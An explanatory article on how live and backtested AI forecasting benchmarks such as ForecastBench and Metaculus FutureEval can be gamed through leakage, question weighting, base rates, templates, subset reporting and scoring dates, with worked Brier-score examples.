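# How AI forecasting tests can be gamed even when the answers are not yet known

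## What a live forecasting test measures and what it prevents

In a forecasting test, a forecaster gives a probability in answer to a question about the world, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by March. After the question resolves, meaning its outcome is officially settled, the organiser compares the probability with what happened. Researchers built these tests for people and now use them on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

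A live forecasting test asks questions whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecaster answers. In a backtest, the events have already happened, but the forecaster is supposed to know nothing about what happened after a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls live questions the gold standard, but adds that researchers usually settle for backtests because a live test can take months or years.

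A model whose training ended in June cannot have read about an event in September, so testing it on future events prevents the answers from leaking into its training. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a live test called ForecastBench. Its October 2025 article *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes forecasting as "Future-only, hard to game". Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast public events, calls its live test "guaranteed leak-proof". Both organisations are right about leakage, but preventing leakage does not by itself make a test hard to game. Bastani and colleagues reported that several models had copied the market prices in their prompts.

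### Scoring one forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives the rate cut a 70% probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a test averages them over its questions. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

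The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a 70% forecast that the bank will cut, the score is ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it cuts and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Higher scores are better. In practice, the two rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A 99% forecast for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Its log score is −4.6, and would fall without limit as the forecast approached 100%.

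Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. The table shows the expected scores for four different reports when the forecaster's actual estimate is a 70% chance of the cut.

| Reported probability | Brier if cut | Brier if no cut | Expected Brier | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
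| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

A forecaster that believes an event has probability p and reports r has an expected Brier score of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Brier score partly because it rewards truthful reports in this way.

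The same algebra explains why a raw Brier score means little unless you know which questions were asked. An event's base rate is how often events of its kind happen. A forecaster that knows and reports only the base rate can expect a Brier score of 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen one time in twenty. Lower scores are better, so the second looks far better, but it reflects no extra skill.

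Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected score on a single question by reporting the probability it actually believes. Honest reporting may not be the best strategy for a forecaster that wants to finish first among two hundred entrants, or that can choose which questions to answer.

### What live questions prevent

Information from after the chosen date can get into a backtest through the model's training data, a search engine, or the way the organiser picked the questions. Researchers call this temporal leakage.

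Organisers usually guard against memorised answers by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date on which its developer says its training text ends. But stated cutoffs are approximate, and Karger and colleagues warn that later stages of training can add newer knowledge. Paleka and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's answers gave its cutoff as October 2023 and stated that it had no later knowledge. When the prompt stated a cutoff of November 2023, the model produced the date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. This is not conclusive, since newspapers had discussed such a meeting in October and the date may have been a guess.

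Auditors commonly look for memorisation by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to the human crowd. A model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, and this affects its scores in the same way as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes from a backtest cannot be used to tell legitimate knowledge from leakage, however many questions the test contains.

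Leaked information can improve a model's score even if the model doesn't remember the answer outright. In Zhang and Stadie's account, it moves the forecast a model would otherwise make some fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. That leaves (1 − w) of the error and therefore (1 − w)² of the Brier score. If the bank did cut in the earlier example, and w is one half, the 70% forecast moves to 85% and its Brier score falls by three quarters, from 0.09 to 0.0225.

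Leaks through web search are easier to see. Many backtests let a model search the web with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions and some 39,000 retrieved pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One source of leaks was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and whose owners kept adding launches through 2023.

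They then measured the effect on 93 questions from 2025, all chosen because the search had returned a page with the answer. An open-weight OpenAI model scored 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most (lower is better). On these questions, leak-free pages barely improved the score, so almost all of the apparent benefit of search came from leakage. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions, but *ForecastGym* (2026) found the same pattern with other search providers. A Gemini model scored 0.080 and 0.137 on filtered results from two of them, better than any model or the market scored on evidence captured live.

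The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a 2025 backtest reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not have resolved yes by 2025. A system that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a set by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in a set by Tao and colleagues, needed little or no forecasting for similar reasons.

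Live questions prevent all of these problems. There is no outcome to memorise, a search engine needs no date filter, and the organiser cannot select questions by how they turned out. But results take longer, and ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a new model to its leaderboard. Backtests remain attractive for quick comparisons, and Zhang and Stadie would keep them if the auditor has an outside reference, such as a second model whose training ended before the events. Using such references, they detected memorisation at one cutoff and found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models whose before-and-after gaps had looked suspicious. Their method can miss small effects, but leakage through search looks like the larger problem at present.

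### The tests in use

The live format is older than language models. From 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a forecasting tournament as part of a programme that aimed to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness of intelligence forecasts", according to *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*. Five research teams competed on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The agency ranked them by cumulative Brier score, and the Good Judgment Project won. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the plain average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Each year the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They kept their lead the following year, which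 is decent evidence that the scores reflected skill and not just luck.

ForecastBench uses superforecasters as its human benchmark. Every two weeks FRI issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where traders' prices serve as probabilities. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series using templates, such as whether the Philippines will see more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The Baseline leaderboard ranks models that run without access to tools or market forecasts, while the Tournament leaderboard accepts any method. The main score is now the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as one minus the square root of the mean Brier score, expressed as a percentage. A forecaster who answers 50%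 to every question scores 50%.

By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Tournament leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute extends to newer questions by statistical extrapolation. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

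Metaculus runs FutureEval. One part ranks standard models that all use the same simple prompt. Another is an open tournament for developers' forecasting bots, held three times a year with $50,000 in prizes each time. Ten professional forecasters answer a subset of the questions. Scores are based on log scores and measure how much better or worse a forecaster does than the others. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. The professionals answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points by summer, far too small to distinguish from chance.

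Prophet Arena draws its questions from prediction markets and had 1,367 resolved events by October 2025 (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025). It gives every model the same news sources and market prices, so that differences in score come from reasoning and not from search. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports the Brier score alongside calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and the money a forecaster would have made by betting against the market.

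### When a test is gameable

Using live questions restricts only what forecasters can know about the outcomes. It doesn't determine which questions the organiser asks, how soon they resolve, whether a market has already published a good estimate, or how many entries one developer may submit.

A test can be gamed if its score can rise without the forecasts getting better, whether or not anyone intends it. Forecasts are better if they would also score better on new questions of the kind the test is meant to represent, so some easy tricks are legitimate. For example, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that most winning bots average several forecasts. If the average is also more accurate on next season's questions, the forecasts have improved.

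Leaving intent out of the definition matters because organisers already guard against deliberate cheating, while exploits that arise in good faith are harder to stop. Karger and colleagues, for example, originally gave developers 24 hours to answer 1,000 questions, so that nobody could practicably fill in the answers by hand. But Paleka and colleagues observe that exploitation "is not necessarily adversarial" and can follow from ordinary efforts to raise a benchmark score. A developer might try ten prompts on last season's questions and keep the best. If most of last season's events did not happen, the winning prompt may be the one that makes the model favour "no". The developer would then have exploited the question set unintentionally, and would probably report the higher score as progress.

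Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that such flaws inflated any particular claim about AI forecasters. They also acknowledge that a flaw that helps every entrant equally could leave the ranking unchanged. But if some entrants exploit a flaw more than others, the ranking changes too.

Opportunities for gaming arise as an organiser designs and runs a test, and a reader can judge a published claim by considering them in the same order. The organiser first chooses the questions, which determine what kind of skill the test can measure. The organiser then sets the date on which forecasters answer and the date on which to count the resolved questions, and picks a scoring rule. Some entrants will leave questions blank, by accident or by choice, so the organiser has to decide how to score blanks. Others will join late and answer different questions, so their scores need a common scale. Where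 a market already prices the event, the organiser must decide whether forecasters see that price and, if they do, how to measure what they add to it. Rankings and prizes come last, but entrants usually know the prize rules from the start and can adapt to them on every question.

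## Choosing the questions

The choice of questions can change which forecaster wins even if nobody changes a forecast. In ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, Karger and colleagues scored models on 5,492 forecasts for dataset questions and 897 for market questions. They averaged the scores for each kind separately, then took the mean of the two averages as the overall score. The table shows the Brier scores of three leading models. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows what the overall score would be if every forecast counted equally.

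| Model | Dataset questions | Market questions | Mean of the two | Every forecast counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.169 | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4o | 0.186 | 0.069 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.162 | 0.106 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

Lower scores are better. Claude won under the official weights, GPT-4o was best on market questions, and Gemini was best on dataset questions. Gemini would have won if every forecast had counted equally. Claude leads when market questions carry between about 20% and 65% of the weight. All three models saw the market price in their prompts, so the market column partly measures how closely they followed it.

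### Base rates and the ranking

Some questions affect a Brier score more than others, even if the organiser weights them all equally. Under the earlier formula, a forecaster who knows only the base rate b, and answers b every time, has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time, 0.09 for those that happen one time in ten, and 0.01 for those that happen one time in a hundred. Since a perfect score is 0, b(1 − b) is also the most that anyone can gain over the base rate, so skill at forecasting rare events can barely change the average.

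Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster has perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the even-odds questions. Its average Brier score is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events, but lowers its score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is (0.0475 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.10, and it wins because lower scores are better.

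A score of 0.15 on even-odds questions takes skill. A calibrated forecaster could get it by always answering either 82% or 18%, and would be on the right side 82% of the time. But perfect foresight about rare events is much harder, and more useful if the events are wars or bank failures. The ranking reverses if the organiser asks 20 even-odds questions and 80 about rare events. The forecaster who predicts rare events perfectly then scores 0.05 and the other scores 0.068. They tie when about 32% of the questions are at even odds.

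Paleka and colleagues write that no skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. If a test has as many rare events as 40% and 60% events combined, this holds only when the rare events have less than about a 1% chance of happening. Telling 40% events from 60% events improves the expected score on them by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, while perfect foresight about events with a 5% chance improves the score on those by 0.0475.

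Human forecasters have the same problem. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a forecaster describes beating the crowd on most of the low-probability questions in a set but doing badly on one with an intermediate probability. That question explained most of the variance in performance across the set.

The format of the questions can also change the results. Half of the 1,000 questions in ForecastBench's first round were combination questions, which paired two ordinary questions and asked for the probability of each joint outcome, such as both events happening or only the first. On 200 ordinary questions, superforecasters led the best model by 0.026 Brier points. When Karger and colleagues added combination questions, the lead grew to 0.054. Given the same prompt and information, GPT-4o trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.015 on the ordinary questions but led it by 0.001 once the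 combination questions were added. The superforecasters did not answer the combination questions themselves. Karger and colleagues calculated their answers by treating the paired events as independent, which put the humans at a disadvantage, so their real lead was probably larger.

### Templates that developers can learn

Paleka and colleagues reprint a breakdown of ForecastBench's question bank, from which it draws each round. Of the 6,402 questions, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and unrest. Questions from forecasting platforms were also unbalanced, with about half of those from Polymarket, a prediction market, being about sport. Paleka and colleagues also found that the questions made from datasets followed a few basic templates, mostly about whether a number in a data series would rise.

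The test is less lopsided than its question bank. Karger and colleagues aim to draw an equal number of questions from each source and then spread them across topics. The five data sources together make up half the overall score, so ACLED, one of them, should account for about 10% of it.

Some of this has since changed. By October 2025, Bastani and colleagues listed only ordinary questions, with no combination questions. One of the four market sources, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has closed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced updated dataset questions for the autumn. It also announced quantile questions, which ask for a value rather than a probability, such as the price that a stock has a 95% chance of staying below.

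Balanced sampling stops one topic from dominating, but developers can still learn the templates. FRI publishes its code, its question sets and their resolutions, and Karger and colleagues say they intend the data for training forecasting models. The riot template compares a country's count over 30 days with its 30-day average for the previous 360 days. Suppose a country had 4 riots in ten of the last twelve 30-day periods and 20 in each of the other two. The average is 6.7, and only two of the periods exceeded it. If that pattern continues, a developer can answer 17% without reading any news and expect a Brier score of 0.14, against 0.25 for answering 50%. Another template's question is whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on the resolution date than on the forecast date. If the forecast is made in July and resolves in January, a developer can answer from the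 season alone.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that developers have every incentive to "teach to the test". AI teams in 2026 can study the question templates and data sources in advance, whereas the superforecasters of 2024 saw the questions without such preparation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

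Good Judgment does not show that any particular entrant tuned its system this way, and estimating base rates is part of forecasting. A system that has learned how often riot counts exceed their average forecasts riot counts better, but it may be no better at forecasting a coup. Tuning to templates becomes gaming when someone presents the score as evidence of general forecasting skill.

New templates would help tell the two apart. If a system's lead over untuned models shrinks when the templates change, the system had probably learned the old ones. But changing templates makes scores harder to compare over time, and if FRI keeps publishing everything, developers can study the new templates after a single round. An organiser could keep some templates secret until the forecasts are submitted, but outsiders could then check less of the test beforehand.

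### Which questions require judgment

FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting skill in some ways. It thinks language models may have an advantage on dataset questions because these reward looking up data and establishing base rates, whereas market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events. FRI uses both because software can generate dataset questions in large numbers and market questions add variety. Karger and colleagues also note that many of the most important questions, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, have no data series to draw on.

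Bastani and colleagues state that dataset and market questions count equally but don't defend the choice. Counting every forecast equally instead would give most of the weight to the templated dataset questions, because ForecastBench scores a dataset question at up to eight dates and a market question only once. But with equal weights for the two kinds, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset results. Each market question therefore has about nine times the weight of a dataset result, so a few surprising market outcomes could shift the human benchmark.

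In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that many market questions are really "dataset questions in market clothing", such as those about the price of a commodity on a given date. Two more of its examples, taken from FRI's footnotes, are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records settle these questions. One of ForecastBench's source platforms even settled RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will ACLED record 10,000 or more fatalities due to battles in Yemen?* (2023) from the same database that supplies ForecastBench's riot questions. That question predates ForecastBench, but it shows the kind of question found on such platforms.

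Good Judgment is right that the labels are unreliable, since they record where a question came from rather than what it takes to answer it. But a database can settle a question that still requires judgment to forecast. The Messi question depends on injuries, tactics and how far each team gets, and there are few past World Cups to use as data. Forecasters can rely much more on data for the July question, because they have decades of records and the current year's temperatures. An organiser could instead sort questions by whether past data alone give a usable forecast.

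In April 2026, whether AI appeared to beat superforecasters depended on the type of question. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. At the same time, a Google DeepMind model ranked above them on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By July, FRI reported that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too, so the evidence for parity no longer comes only from dataset questions.

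Good Judgment would prefer topics nominated by public and private decision-makers. That would make the test more relevant to its clients' problems, but it would also give whoever selects the nominations a lot of influence over the ranking. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions and asks how far this success carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions. A conditional question might ask how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Changing the weights on ForecastBench's existing questions cannot show how well AI handles these other kinds.

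### Comparing a score with the base rate

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) shows why a Brier score of 0.183 should not be judged by how far it beats the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. The researchers sampled 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and gave them to four Claude models and two older, smaller Qwen models. The models saw only the question and could not search the web. This was a backtest, but the same arithmetic applies to live questions.

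About 1,500 of the questions resolved after June 2025. On these, a forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes (the base rate), would have scored 0.216. That implies that about 68% of the questions had the same answer. The Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The best of them beat a forecaster who always answered 50% by 0.067, but anyone who knew the base rate could have gained about half of that margin. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210, which was statistically indistinguishable from the base-rate forecaster's score. The smaller one scored 0.234, better than always answering 50% but significantly worse than always giving the base rate.

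The Brier Index has the same limitation. Kučinskas and colleagues scaled it so that always answering 50% scores 50%. On Li and colleagues' questions, the constant base-rate forecast would score 53.5% and the smaller Qwen model 51.6%. Anyone who took 50% to mean "no skill" would conclude that the Qwen model has some skill, even though it scores below the constant forecast.

The base rate can also hide a decline in skill. Li and colleagues split the Brier score of a Claude Opus model into three parts, using a standard formula:

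Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b).

The model scored 0.207 on questions that resolved before 2025 and 0.193 on those that resolved after June 2025, an apparent improvement of 0.014. But discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate questions with different chances of a "yes", fell from 0.048 to 0.034. Calibration improved by 0.011, and the base-rate term dropped by 0.018 because the later outcomes were more lopsided. The model's advantage over the base rate shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022.

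Li and colleagues' comparison may still overstate the models' skill. June 2025 is earlier than the stated training cutoffs of three of the four Claude models, so they could have memorised some outcomes. A single base rate for the whole set is also easy to beat. In the earlier example with 50 even-odds and 50 rare questions, a forecaster who always answers with the overall base rate of 27.5% scores 0.199. One who recognises which group each question belongs to, and gives that group's base rate, scores 0.149 and so appears to beat the base rate by 0.05 without knowing anything about individual events. Similarly, a language model may know that some kinds of Polymarket question rarely resolve "yes". On the other hand, these models are no longer the best available and had no access to news, so the study is weak evidence of how well current systems forecast.

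### Choosing a subset afterwards

Once the results are in, an entrant can improve its score by choosing which ones to report. Li and colleagues' breakdown by topic shows how much this can help. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 overall but 0.102 on geopolitics (lower is better). The newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 overall and 0.229 on the same geopolitics questions, but 0.129 on weather. A company could make either model look like an excellent forecaster by reporting only a topic on which it did well. Some topic scores also rest on few questions. There were only 34 on geopolitics and ten on entertainment, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.036.

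Chance easily produces gaps of this kind. Li and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so an average over 34 questions has a standard error of about 0.034. If a model were equally good at nine topics, with 34 questions on each, its score on its best topic would typically be about 0.05 better than its true average. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models on ForecastBench were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. At that rate, reporting only the best topic would improve a model's score by about as much as three years of progress.

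Li and colleagues conclude that a question's topic matters far more than which Claude model answers it. Some of the spread between topics is probably noise from the smaller groups, and some may come from differences in base rates, which they don't report by topic.

An entrant can choose among rounds, horizons and leaderboards in the same way. If it may skip questions, it can also choose which ones to answer before the results arrive. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns against judging forecasters by their best rankings or number of top-ten finishes, because this rewards overconfidence. Organisers can also influence the rankings by cancelling a question as ambiguous after seeing who got it right, or by changing the weights between rounds.

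Selecting a subset of questions often leaves signs. The claim may cover fewer questions than the test contained, or use a category that the organiser had not defined. The advantage should also shrink on the next round's questions, so the remedy is to treat a surprisingly good result on one topic as a hypothesis and test it on new questions, which usually means waiting for another round to resolve.

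### Checks on the question set

An organiser can prevent much of this by publishing the sampling rule before the round opens. The rule should state how many questions come from each source and topic, how much each group counts, which subsets the organiser will report, when it may cancel a question, and how it will handle questions that resolve early. The organiser can publish this without revealing the questions or any templates it wants to keep secret.

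Results should then appear separately for each group, with the number of questions beside each score. ForecastBench already does this for its two main kinds of question, so anyone can recalculate its first ranking with different weights. Smaller groups give more detail, but their scores are noisier. With 34 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 0.07, larger than most of the differences people want to measure. Pooling several rounds reduces the margin but delays the result.

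Every result should appear with the base-rate score, both for each group of questions and for the whole set. This is particularly important for market questions. Dominus found that half of the market questions in ForecastBench had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so very low Brier scores are normal there. Readers can easily calculate the base-rate score themselves for any claim that includes the outcomes.

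## Setting the forecast date and the scoring date

A test's scores change as its questions resolve, even if nobody revises a forecast. Some kinds of question resolve sooner than others, so early results cover a different mix of questions from the one that forecasters answered. Later forecasts also tend to score better, because most events become easier to predict as they approach.

### Early scores and short horizons

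ForecastBench asks for eight forecasts on each dataset question, with resolution dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years after the forecast. Karger and colleagues published scores for horizons of up to 180 days. The ten-year forecasts from their first round will not resolve until 2034.

At the shortest horizons, "nothing changes" is often a strong forecast. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a September 2025 question about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Suppose such a record is broken once every five years on average. The table compares a forecaster who is certain that nothing will change with one who knows the true probability.

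| Horizon | Chance that the record falls | Expected Brier score, certain of no change | Expected Brier score, true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 180 days | 9% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 year | 18% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 3 years | 45% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better. The two forecasters' scores are indistinguishable at seven days and 0.20 apart at three years. Share prices pose the opposite problem, because whether a share will be higher in a week is close to a coin toss, so almost everyone scores about 0.25. One-week results are weak evidence of skill on either kind of question, though they may be stronger evidence where recent data help, as with riot counts.

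ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard relies heavily on results from short-term forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an entry appears there once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after submission. By then, only the seven-day forecasts from the entry's first round can have come due.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard, and some commentators said that AI had caught up. By 13 April, more questions had resolved and three of the four entries ranked below the superforecasters. Good Judgment calls the March result "noise in a small sample".

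The sample was certainly small enough for bad luck to explain the drop. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, as in Li and colleagues' Polymarket study, an average over 225 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 0.026, which is more than the best models were gaining in a year. The real margin is probably wider, since about a fifth of the dataset questions concern share prices, and a single fall in the market can settle many of them the same way. Longer horizons could also explain the drop. An entry that forecasts well only a week ahead would lose ground as its 30-day forecasts came due, and the rankings alone are not enough to distinguish this from bad luck.

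By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. FRI said its analysis suggested such early results were robust, though not final. The March claims were premature, but later results were consistent with them.

ForecastBench updates its rankings nightly, so a developer who checks every night and announces the first lead has many chances to catch a lucky one. An organiser can prevent this by stating in advance when a result will count. ForecastBench does this for its main leaderboard with its 50-day wait, although by then only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts from an entry's first round have come due. Publishing a separate score for each horizon, next to the score of a "nothing changes" forecast, would show readers how much skill the early results reflect, but each score would be based on fewer questions.

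### Questions that can resolve early in only one direction

If a question asks whether something will happen by December, the organiser can resolve it as Yes as soon as the event happens, but can't resolve it as No until the deadline.

Suppose a test has 100 such questions with a 12-month deadline, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. One forecaster knows the base rate and answers 30% to every question, while another answers 90%. The organiser scores only the questions that have resolved so far.

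| Scoring date | Resolved questions | Always 30% | Always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | about 8, all Yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After 6 months | 15, all Yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After 12 months | 30 Yes, 70 No | 0.21 | 0.57 |

For most of the year, the honest forecaster scores far worse than the reckless one. After three months, the honest forecaster scores 30% on the Brier Index, where higher is better, and the reckless one scores 90%. At the end of the year, the honest forecaster scores 54% and the reckless one 25%. Waiting for more questions to resolve doesn't help until the deadline, because every question that resolves earlier resolves Yes.

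A rolling test has a milder form of the same problem, which is worst when the test is new. If the organiser issues 100 of these questions every month, 74% of the resolved questions will be Yes after one year and 38% after two, although the true rate is 30%. After one year, a forecaster who always answers 90% still beats one who honestly answers 30%, scoring 0.22 against 0.38. After two years, the best constant answer is 38%, but it beats the honest 30% by only 0.006.

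Even in a live test, an entrant who knows the scoring date can work out an answer from it, as with the backtest question about Queen Elizabeth. A question with a December deadline counts in March only if its answer is Yes, and if it doesn't count, the forecast doesn't affect the March ranking.

Developers can also exploit this by accident, since a prompt tuned on only the questions that resolved within the first three months will probably push forecasts towards Yes.

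Other questions can resolve early only as No, such as one from IARPA's tournament about whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012. Including both kinds doesn't stop entrants from exploiting the bias, because they can tell from the wording which way each question can resolve early and shift their forecasts that way. Questions about a value on a fixed date, like most of ForecastBench's dataset questions, don't have this problem.

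The remedy is to group questions by scheduled closing date and score each group when that date arrives. A question with a December deadline that resolves Yes in March is then scored in December, along with all the others that had the same deadline. Paleka and colleagues recommend the equivalent for backtests, keeping only questions for which every possible outcome could be verified by the scoring date. A reader can check a published result by comparing the share of Yes outcomes among questions that resolved early with the share among questions that reached their deadlines.

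Scoring by closing date means a test of 12-month questions produces no results for a year. To get some results sooner, an organiser can ask for the probability that each event will happen within three months, six months and a year. The organiser can then score all 100 three-month forecasts after three months, including the 92 or so that resolved No.

Karger and colleagues score unresolved market questions immediately. Until a question resolves, they use the squared distance between the forecast and the latest crowd forecast on the source platform. In the example, about 8 events have happened after three months, and 22 of the remaining 92 will happen later. If the crowd puts each of those 92 at 24%, the honest forecaster, who always answers 30%, scores 0.04. Always answering 90% scores 0.40, which is worse, so the honest forecaster is ahead again.

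These provisional scores are too low, since a forecast that matches a crowd price of 60% scores 0 at first but has an expected score of 0.24 once the question resolves. They also penalise anyone who knows more than the crowd until the crowd catches up. An organiser should therefore show provisional and final scores separately.

### The advantage of waiting

In Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena data, both language models and prediction markets generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market overtook them near the end because it reflected breaking news faster. The comparison therefore depends partly on how many late forecasts the organiser includes. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts made within three hours of resolution, when access to live information matters more than reasoning. Over the remaining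 forecasts, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference too small to show which was better.

Human tournaments had to deal with timing because they let people revise their forecasts for weeks or months. IARPA's tournament used the mean daily Brier score. Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the organisers calculated a Brier score for every day a question was open and averaged these into one score per question. The organisers then averaged across questions, so a question open for a year counted no more than one open for a week. The competing teams had to forecast every question every day, so none could gain by starting late.

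Individual volunteers could start whenever they liked. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that most studies of them averaged each person's score only from the day of their first forecast. Volunteers could improve that average by waiting until the question became easier. Three studies instead filled in each earlier day with the average score of everyone who had a forecast that day. This removes much, but not all, of the advantage of waiting.

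Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and the group's average score improves steadily from 0.25 on the first day to 0.05 on the last. A strong forecaster always does 0.02 better than the group. A slow starter does 0.03 worse than the group for the first 80 days and 0.02 better after that. The table shows their scores if they forecast throughout, and the score either would get by waiting until day 80.

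| Forecaster | Earlier days ignored | Group's score filled in | Score for a 50% forecast filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, forecasts throughout | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Slow starter, forecasts throughout | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Either one, waits until day 80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

If the organiser ignores the days before a forecaster's first forecast, both forecasters should wait. If the organiser fills in the group's score for those days, the strong forecaster loses by waiting, but the slow starter still gains, because for 80 days it gets credit for other people's forecasts, which keep improving as news arrives. Filling in the score for a 50% forecast gives both of them a reason to start on the first day, as long as they can beat that score.

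Schuler and colleagues compared these rules on the Good Judgment Project's data, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions open for an average of 112 days. The methods that accounted for missing days agreed closely with one another, but much less with the plain average. Forecasters who had received probability training or worked in teams had slightly better plain averages, but this advantage was not detectable with the methods that accounted for missing days.

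Schuler and colleagues recommend filling in missing days with the score for a 50% forecast and giving later days more weight. They reason that an error made late, when the question has become easy, is stronger evidence of low skill than an early error. They support their recommendation partly with a simulation in which better forecasters tend to start earlier. When they removed that link, the methods that counted missing days no longer beat the plain average. Filling in missing days is therefore easier to justify as a way to discourage waiting than as a way to measure skill. The extra weight on later days is even harder to justify, because a government preparing for a war, for example, would probably rather have the accurate forecast early.

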